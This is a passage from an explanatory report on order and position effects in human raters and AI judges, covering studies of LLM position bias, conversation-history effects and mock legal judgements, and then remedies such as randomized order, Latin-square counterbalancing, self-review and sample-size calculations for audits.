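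Some of that 40% may be chance, since a judge that chose at random would reach 50%. GPT-3.5 was erratic, choosing the first description 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same task on the same day. But random choice can't explain rates of choosing the first option as extreme as 11% and 92%.

Position can also outweigh a difference that matters. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* asked models to choose between a genuine clinical guideline and a sham one. They chose the genuine guideline 82% of the time when it came first and 37% when it came second. In the reward-model formula with a position bonus, these figures give d = 0.50 for being genuine and b = 1.04 for coming first, so position counted about twice as much as being genuine. The figures combine several models, and the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which chose the first option 96% of the time.

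### Finding the flaw and still choosing wrongly

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) used harder material to test whether order matters only when a judge can't tell which option is better. They took descriptions of experiments from published machine learning papers and made a second version of each with one methodological flaw, typically changing about 2% of a 1,050-word text. Models saw each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to choose the sounder version.

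The strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, chose correctly in 86% to 88% of single comparisons, but they were correct in both orders for only about 78% of pairs. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 66% and 43%. Its verdict changed with the order in 871 pairs (47%), compared with 23% of pairs for Opus 4.7 and 14% for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When a model was right in only one order, that order was often the one that showed the original experiment first.

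Ebadian and colleagues examined the explanations that models gave when they were right in only one order. Another model, Opus 4.7, checked each explanation against a description of the planted flaw. Opus 4.6's explanations identified the flaw and why it mattered in 92% of these cases. It could identify the flaw in one order and still choose the flawed experiment in the other, which looks more like preference distortion than tie-breaking.

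However, a model's explanation of its choice doesn't prove what caused it. The two texts were nearly identical, so a model that favoured the first because it came first would still have to justify the choice by criticising the one real difference between them. The 92% is good evidence that Opus 4.6 could explain the flaw, but weaker evidence that the flaw determined its choice.

Order also matters more often in the test than in ordinary work. Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models had solved in both orders, so a larger share of the remaining pairs were order-dependent. Each model judged each order only once, so some reversals may be random. Experts judged about 86% of the pairs valid, and the rest may have no clear right answer.

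Scoring each experiment separately avoids any effect of pair order, but it lowered every model's accuracy by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5's accuracy fell to 69%. Opus 4.6, which had the strongest position bias, lost the least accuracy.

### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

An AI judge can also see earlier items and verdicts when it rates a new item, because developers sometimes put many items through one conversation to save money. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested the effect of this history on 12 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready to use or a comment was appropriate. Each item came either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 others whose answers were mostly "yes", mostly "no" or evenly mixed.

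The conversation history changed a model's usual answer in 15.3% of comparisons. The effect was about twice as large on items where the model's answers already varied in new conversations. Five earlier items had about as much influence as fifty. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B, it made no difference whether five one-sided verdicts came at the start of a long conversation, came at the end or were spread throughout.

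Temkit describes the shift as a pull towards "no", but the paper's formula shows a shift towards "yes". "No" answers became 11 points less common after a mostly negative history and 10 points less common after a mixed one, while "yes" answers became 5 points more common after a mostly positive history. One of the paper's examples also shows a shift towards "yes". GPT-4.1 Nano rejected an insulting comment all ten times in a new conversation, but accepted it all ten times after a mostly negative history. The shift was larger after negative verdicts than after positive ones, which resembles a contrast effect. But a mixed history had almost the same effect as a negative one, so most of the shift doesn't seem to depend on what the earlier verdicts were.

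In a follow-up experiment, three small models each judged 21 items in a row in a single conversation, so their earlier verdicts built up as history. The share of "no" answers rose from 7% near the start to 100% two-thirds of the way through. But the items ran from clearly acceptable through borderline to clearly unacceptable, so a judge who saw each one separately would also have moved from "yes" to "no". Temkit acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the history from the effect of the items. On average, the verdicts didn't differ significantly from those the models gave in new conversations, which suggests that the items explain much of the rise.

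No human raters saw the same sequences, so the study can't show whether models are more susceptible than people. AI judges do have one clear advantage, because a project can start a new conversation for every item, while a person can't forget the previous item.

### People and models on the same cases

The best direct comparison of people and models uses six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the cases that 120 people, including judges, prosecutors and defence attorneys, had read in an earlier experiment. Each case had a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence, shown in either order. People and models rated guilt from 1 to 10, either once at the end or once after each block. The table shows the average final ratings.

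| Judge | Ratings requested | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | One | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| People | Two | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | One | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Two | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | One | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Two | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |

People and both models showed recency, and the gap between orders was wider for all three when they also gave a rating halfway through. GPT-5.2 had a much smaller order effect than people did. Its gap of 0.23 when it gave only one rating could come from chance differences in which cases appeared in each order, but its order effect across all conditions was clearly significant.

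GPT-4o's gaps look similar to people's, but the extra rating affected its judgements differently. In people, it strengthened the influence of whichever evidence came last, lowering guilt ratings when that evidence was exonerating and raising them when it was incriminating. In GPT-4o, it raised guilt ratings in both orders. A researcher using GPT-4o to predict how an extra question affects people would therefore get the direction wrong when the exonerating evidence came last.

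Instructions didn't remove the order effect in either model. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason carefully reduced the gap by about 0.3 points. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating increased the gap by about 0.4 points.

In a second comparison, the order of questions affected AI models more than people. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* compared models' answers with those people gave in a 2019 experiment. Both were told that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse, and that one of them had recently performed surgery. They estimated the chance that this person was the doctor and, either before or after that, how many doctors and nurses perform surgery. On a scale where 1 means that the two orders produced completely separate sets of answers, the order effect was 0.74 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 0.54 for GPT-4o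 and 0.33 for people. In a similar task about pilots, order affected the models but not the people.

These figures exaggerate the practical difference. Claude's typical answer was 95% when the main question came first and 100% when it came later, but its answers varied so little that this small shift separated the two sets. The shift was also an improvement in one respect, because Claude nearly always estimated that no nurses perform surgery, and anyone who believes that should be certain the person was the doctor.

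Models also can't show how order effects vary from person to person. A rough calculation from Bessis and colleagues' statistics suggests that, after accounting for order and the number of ratings, differences between the six cases explain over 90% of the remaining variation in GPT-5.2's ratings, compared with about a quarter for people. Running GPT-5.2 720 times is therefore more like asking one person 720 times than asking 720 people. For instance, it couldn't show whether order affects everyone slightly or a few people strongly, as Sarnoff found with cards.

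An AI judge can help researchers find material where order might matter, but researchers still have to test their human raters to measure how order affects them. The judge's bias may run in the opposite direction from the raters', and it may change with the prompt or the next version of the model.

### Is averaging over both orders enough?

Averaging over both orders gives each response the same advantage from position, but it can still hide a real preference. Yin and colleagues give an example in which a model assigns a value of 5 to option A and 5.1 to option B, and adds 0.2 to whichever comes first. At a temperature of zero, a setting that makes a model give its most likely answer nearly every time, it chooses A when A is first and B when B is first. The average is a tie, as it would be if the options had equal value.

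A higher temperature makes the answers more random, so the preference can show up over many repetitions. In the example, B might win 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% overall. Yin and colleagues tested 12 pairs of colours this way and found a significant preference in eight. They had chosen pairs where order changed the answer, so the result doesn't show how common hidden preferences are.

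The pull towards 50%, which Cai and colleagues proved, can also be large. In the data that Żatuchin reanalysed, Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions over human ones 63% of the time. Among products where it made the same choice in both orders, it chose its own 83% of the time.

If a project has the judge's probabilities, not just its verdicts, it can reduce this loss by averaging the log-odds. For example, if the two clinical guideline results were one judge's probabilities, averaging 82.3% and 36.7% would give 59.5%, which corresponds to a score difference of 0.38. Averaging their log-odds would recover the full 0.50, because the position bonus is equal and opposite in the two orders and so cancels.

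Neither method helps when a judge prefers the worse option in both orders. The results in *Tampered ML* imply that Opus 4.6 was right in both orders for 43% of pairs and wrong in both for about 10%. Averaging its verdicts across the two orders would leave the other 47% tied and make the wrong 10% look like confident judgements. Some of these errors have nothing to do with position. For example, the models sometimes took extra detail as a sign of rigour even when that detail was the flaw.

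Training a judge to be consistent has the same limitation unless the training also rewards correct verdicts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that rewards both, but the method requires examples with known answers.

Even a small average bias can change which response ranks first. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) studied judges that score responses against a written rubric. GPT-OSS-120B had the least position bias of the judges tested, yet balancing the order in the rubric changed its top-ranked response for 21% to 38% of prompts. Removing position bias didn't necessarily bring a judge's scores closer to human ratings, partly because human ratings are also biased.

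## Which remedies work, and what does each leave uncorrected?

Remedies can change either the order in which raters see the material or how they judge it. Changing the order has a more predictable effect, because its effect on the average label can be calculated with simple arithmetic. The effect of a checklist or a warning depends on how raters respond to it, and few researchers have tested these remedies against order effects.

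### Random order

The simplest remedy is to have software randomise the order for each label. *Architectural Vulnerability and Reliability Challenges in AI Text Annotation* (2025) notes that survey researchers have long shuffled answer options because some people favour the first option and others the last. Shuffling takes almost no effort, and on average it stops order from favouring one source.

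The software should draw a new order for every label. In a test for *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), AI judges ranked responses from five models 15,000 times. If position made no difference, each position would hold the winning response 20% of the time. The actual shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, a small spread but much too large to be chance. The researchers therefore randomized the order separately for every judgement. Reusing one shuffle for all the judges would have kept the same response in the best position each time.

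Randomizing the order doesn't correct any individual label, because a rater who follows whichever note comes last will still do so. In the houseplant example, 48% of raters accepted the answer when the doubtful note came last and 62% when it came first. Random order would give about 55%, which is right only if the two orders cause equal and opposite errors.

Giving each rater a random order also makes raters disagree more. In the earlier example of a strong position bonus, a response wins 92% of the time in first place and 18% in second. If all the raters see the same order, two of them agree about 78% of the time, averaged over the two possible orders. If each rater gets a random order, agreement falls to about 51%. A project that discards items with low agreement would then discard this one.

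Coin tosses can also come out unevenly. With three raters per item, all three see the same order a quarter of the time.

### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing prevents uneven splits by assigning the orders in fixed proportions. With two responses and four raters, two raters see each order. Longer sequences are harder, because six pieces of evidence have 720 possible orders. A Latin square reduces these to six. It is a grid in which each piece appears once in every row and once in every column, and each row is the order for one group of raters. Here is a square for four pieces of evidence, A to D:

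| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | D | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A | D |
| Group 3 | C | D | B | A |
| Group 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each piece appears once in each position. In this particular square, each piece also comes immediately after every other piece exactly once, which matters if a strong argument makes the next one look weak. A square for six pieces with the same property has A, B, F, C, E, D as its first row. Each later row replaces every letter in the row above with the next one in the alphabet, with F becoming A.

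An easier way to build a square is to move the first piece to the end for each new row, but then each piece doesn't directly follow every other piece equally often. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* used such a square for three questions about social media posts: how manipulative a post was (M), how trustworthy it was (T) and whether the participant would share it (S). The orders were MTS, TSM and SMT, answered by 364, 361 and 343 people. The researchers did not find that question order significantly changed the effect of the training video they were testing. But T comes straight after M in two of these orders, and M never comes straight after T. With three questions, balancing which question follows which takes all six possible orders.

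AI judges that choose a score from a list need a similar procedure, because swapping two items can't balance a longer list. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* repeated the runs so that every score option appeared exactly twice in each position.

Like random order, counterbalancing corrects the average but not individual labels. A Latin square also omits most possible orders. If two notes are confusing only when a particular third note comes before both, a six-row square may include too few such cases to reveal the problem.

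### Should one rater see both orders?

The standard procedure for AI judges is to show each pair in both orders. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends accepting the verdict if it is the same both times and recording a tie if it isn't. With human raters, a second reading doubles the cost, and the rater may remember the first choice and repeat it, which would make an order effect seem smaller than it is.

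The first reading can also influence the second more in one order than in the other, and counterbalancing doesn't cancel that difference. *Modulation of incentivized dishonesty by disgust facial expressions* describes a task in which participants could cheat, with disgusted faces in one half and neutral faces in the other. Those who began with the neutral faces were more likely to cheat once the disgusted faces appeared, while those who began with the disgusted faces tended to start cheating in that half and continue through the neutral one. The first half of a rating experiment could similarly affect the second. One safeguard is to analyse each rater's first reading separately, since no earlier reading can have influenced it.

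Giving the two orders to different raters avoids the memory problem and requires no extra labels if the project already collects several per item. But the rule used for AI judges, which records a tie when the two orders produce different choices, doesn't work here because two people may have different opinions. If two raters with no position bias each choose the better response 75% of the time, they will disagree on 37.5% of pairs. Recording these as ties would lose information about which response is better, so the project should pool the votes from both orders instead.

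Showing the same rater both orders is more useful for measuring bias than for producing labels, if some repeated items keep their original order as a comparison.

### Reversing a debate

Researchers can swap the order of the speeches in each round of a simultaneous debate and show the result to another judge. In a sequential debate, swapping them would put replies before the arguments they answer, so researchers have to generate the debate again with the other side opening.

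*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) used both methods. For each question, 12 simultaneous debates produced 24 verdicts because the judge could read each debate in two orders, while 12 sequential debates produced only 12. Reversing the order of a sequential debate therefore requires a new debate as well as a new verdict.

A new debate reverses the order of the answers only if each model defends the same answer as before. In these sequential debates, the opening model chose its side, so the same answer could go first in both versions. Fixing each model's side in advance prevents this.

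Even then, the arguments will differ between the two versions, so the comparison shows only how much opening or replying helps a side overall. A model may also write a different speech each time it runs, so one debate in each order is not enough.

### One judgement or several?

Under the belief-adjustment model, asking for only one judgement, after all the evidence, should often reduce recency. The results from mock jurors gave this some support, but Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, found strong recency with a single judgement too. They asked experienced auditors in Germany how likely a struggling company was to stay in business for another year. All the auditors gave an initial estimate, then read equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable facts.

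In the first experiment, 161 auditors read four facts and gave a new estimate after each one. Their estimates rose by 8.4 percentage points when the favourable facts came last and fell by 4.0 when the unfavourable facts did, a gap of 12.4 points. In the second, 92 auditors read eight facts and gave one new estimate at the end. The gap was almost the same, at 11.7 points.

The comparison is confounded because the second group had twice as many facts, each about 50% longer. The harder task may have offset any benefit of asking only once. Koch and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which Kennedy found no recency effect among auditors who read eight facts and then gave one judgement. Kennedy's facts averaged 13 words, while Koch and colleagues' averaged 73. A single judgement may therefore prevent recency effects with short notes but not with long answers or debates.

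Replacing running scores with a single final score may introduce primacy. *Number averaging behavior* cites Hendrick and Costantini, who concluded that primacy generally appears only when people give one final evaluation. A project that makes this change should still vary the order of the evidence.

### Justification and self-review

Auditing researchers have tested more direct remedies. According to Koch and colleagues, Kennedy found that accountability reduced recency, and Cushing and Ahlawat found that having to document a judgement did too. In both experiments, participants judged only once, at the end. Kennedy argues that weighing all the evidence together takes effort, which people are more willing to make if they will have to explain themselves.

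Raters need to know before they start reading that they will have to justify their ratings. Lerusse (2024), in *Issue prioritisation decisions by local politicians*, describes work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which accountability eliminated primacy if people learned about it before seeing the evidence but had no effect if they learned about it afterwards. Kruglanski and Freund (1983), in *The freezing and un-freezing of lay inferences*, also expected primacy to weaken when people feared that others would evaluate their judgement, and to strengthen under time pressure. Paying raters by the task may therefore undo some of the benefit of requiring justifications, because it encourages them to hurry.

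Raters who read the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines before starting know they will have to justify their ratings, but nobody appears to have tested whether the justifications reduced order effects.

Lerusse ran a larger test with 1,291 local politicians in Belgium. They read six indicators of school performance, one good, one bad and four neutral, and rated from 0 to 100 how urgently the municipality should improve its schools. Either the good indicator came first and the bad one fifth, or the reverse. Some politicians knew from the start that they would have to justify their rating.

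Those politicians spent 21.6% longer on the evidence (48 seconds instead of 40), but their ratings were no different. This is little evidence about whether justification reduces order effects, because there was hardly any order effect to reduce. Among politicians who didn't have to justify themselves, the average rating was 61.2 with the bad indicator first and 62.7 with the good one first. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is roughly −1.5 to 4.4 points.

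In the experiment, politicians were more likely to drop out if they had to write a justification. If raters did the same, those who stayed might differ from those who left. Lerusse also cites work by Christensen and Moynihan in which justification made politicians more likely to reason towards the conclusion they already favoured.

Self-review has the most encouraging result. *Eliminating recency with self‐review* (Ashton and Kennedy, 2002) found that staff auditors showed recency when judging whether a company could stay in business, but that a simple review of their own work eliminated it. Auditors who did this review were also less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their judgement. A rating project could have raters review all the material again before submitting a label. This would add time to every task, and no one seems to have tested it on AI outputs.

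A project could also choose raters who are less susceptible. Koch and colleagues measured how strongly auditors tended to question evidence, seek more of it and delay judgement. In the first experiment, the recency gap was 7.6 points for auditors above the median on this measure and 16.5 points for the rest. The statistical support was weak (p = 0.087), so this isn't yet a good reason to screen raters for the trait. The same experiment gave clearer support for experience in the client's industry, with each extra point on a seven-point scale going with a gap about 4 points smaller. General auditing experience made no significant difference, so it may be better to hire raters who know the subject than raters who have done more rating.

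### Checklists and warnings

Liu and colleagues suggest asking debate judges to assess each side's evidence, logic and answers to counterarguments before choosing a winner. They take the idea from proposals for courtroom judges and from the scoring sheets used in debating competitions, and they say it needs further testing. They report that such methods have made different judges' decisions more alike, but judges would also agree if they all favoured the first speaker. A checklist might help by sending raters back to material they read earlier. But the order of its questions could also affect the answers, as it did in some of the experiments with tweets.

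A rater who is warned only that order might matter doesn't know whether to give more weight to the first argument or the last, because order effects can go in either direction. Tubbs and colleagues gave their participants training that was much more thorough than a warning, but the participants still showed significant recency. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends telling AI judges to ignore the order of the responses, but that is not evidence that the instruction would work on people.

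A specific warning can reduce a related bias, one caused by repetition. In an experiment in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, participants thought better of an option when some speakers kept repeating selected facts that supported it. The bias averaged 28.3 points without a warning, but about 9 when participants learned that the speakers had a personal interest in the outcome. Participants could tell from that warning whom to distrust and why, which they can't learn from a general warning about order.

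Liu and colleagues' detective debates offer weaker evidence that awareness helps. The 88 judges who could identify which side had used a rhetorical trick chose that side 48% of the time, while the other judges chose it 63% of the time. But the judges identified the side after giving their verdict, and people who have just voted against a side may be more willing to call it biased.

Telling raters that the order is random is meant to keep them from treating the first response as a recommendation. This instruction has a clearer purpose than a general warning, but nobody appears to have tested it.

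### Panels of judges

A panel can make an order effect worse if all its members see the same order. Suppose two debaters are equally convincing, but each judge has a 60% chance of choosing whoever speaks first. A majority vote among five judges then favours the first speaker 68% of the time. If equal numbers of judges see each order, neither side has an advantage.

In a 2026 experiment, Carro and colleagues found that weighted voting, in which some votes count for more than others, raised human accuracy from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it. They didn't test whether panels reduced order effects.

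Discussion among raters can introduce a new order effect. *When Order Matters* (2026) studied groups of three AI agents, one strong and two weaker, that spoke in turn. When the strong model spoke first rather than last, it had more influence on the majority answer and the group was more accurate. Human panels may behave differently, but having members record a verdict before the discussion would at least preserve their independent opinions. Rotating who speaks first would stop the same person from always having the first speaker's influence.

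### How to audit a dataset

An audit starts with recording what each rater saw. For every label, the project should store the order of the responses and any other evidence, the rater's code, the item's place in the session, the previous item and its label, and whether the rater had seen the current item before. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items needed to check consistency. They suggest repeating a small subset of items, which takes far less labeling than repeating all of them.

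The next step is to estimate the effect. *Active Matrix Factorization for Surveys* (2019) does this for a Facebook survey with questions in random order. For each question, the researchers fitted a straight line relating people's answers to the question's position, then calculated how much the answers differed between the last position and the first. They repeated the calculation with the positions shuffled to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. They also tested whether each question affected the answer to the next.

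The effects in that survey were usually below 0.2 standard deviations, which the researchers considered small. But if a project turned such answers into "yes" or "no" labels, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations could raise the share of "yes" labels from 50% to about 58%.

For paired comparisons, the audit should compare how often the same responses win when shown first and when shown second. The project should report the difference with a confidence interval, the number of labels in each order, and separate results for close and clear pairs. It should also include the display order in the published data, so that others can add a position bonus to the reward model. When raters score items one after another, the project can use Wang and Pananjady's correction to flag labels for a second look.

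### How many labels does an audit need?

The standard calculation gives the number of labels needed in each order, n:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of raters who give a certain label in each of the two orders. The value 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when order has no effect, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size.

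| Difference to detect | Shares in the two orders | Labels per order |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 40% and 60% | about 100 |
| 10 points | 45% and 55% | about 390 |
| 5 points | 47.5% and 52.5% | about 1,570 |
| 2 points | 49% and 51% | about 9,800 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. Detecting the 14-point difference in the houseplant example would take about 195 labels per order. Detecting the 1.4-point difference in hate speech labels that Kern and colleagues found would take about 16,500, and they had about 9,000. An audit with 100 labels per order would detect a 5-point effect about one time in nine. If it found nothing, the project could rule out only effects larger than about 14 points.

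These numbers are correct only if the labels are independent, but labels from the same rater tend to be similar. If each rater sees only one order and gives m labels, the project should multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two labels from the same rater. With 20 labels per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 3,060 labels from 153 raters for each order. Labels that share an item cause the same problem if each item appears in only one order.

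Randomizing the order separately for every label avoids much of this problem, because each rater then contributes to both groups and a lenient rater raises both shares about equally. But if order strongly affects only a minority of raters, as Sarnoff found with cards, the audit still needs enough people to estimate how common they are, and collecting more labels from the same few raters won't help with that.

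Showing both orders to each rater can reduce the number of labels further. Suppose one choice in five changes between the two readings, and the changes favour one position by 5 points overall. Detecting this would take about 625 repeated comparisons, or 1,250 labels instead of 3,140. But if raters remember their first choices, fewer choices will change, and the audit will underestimate the effect.
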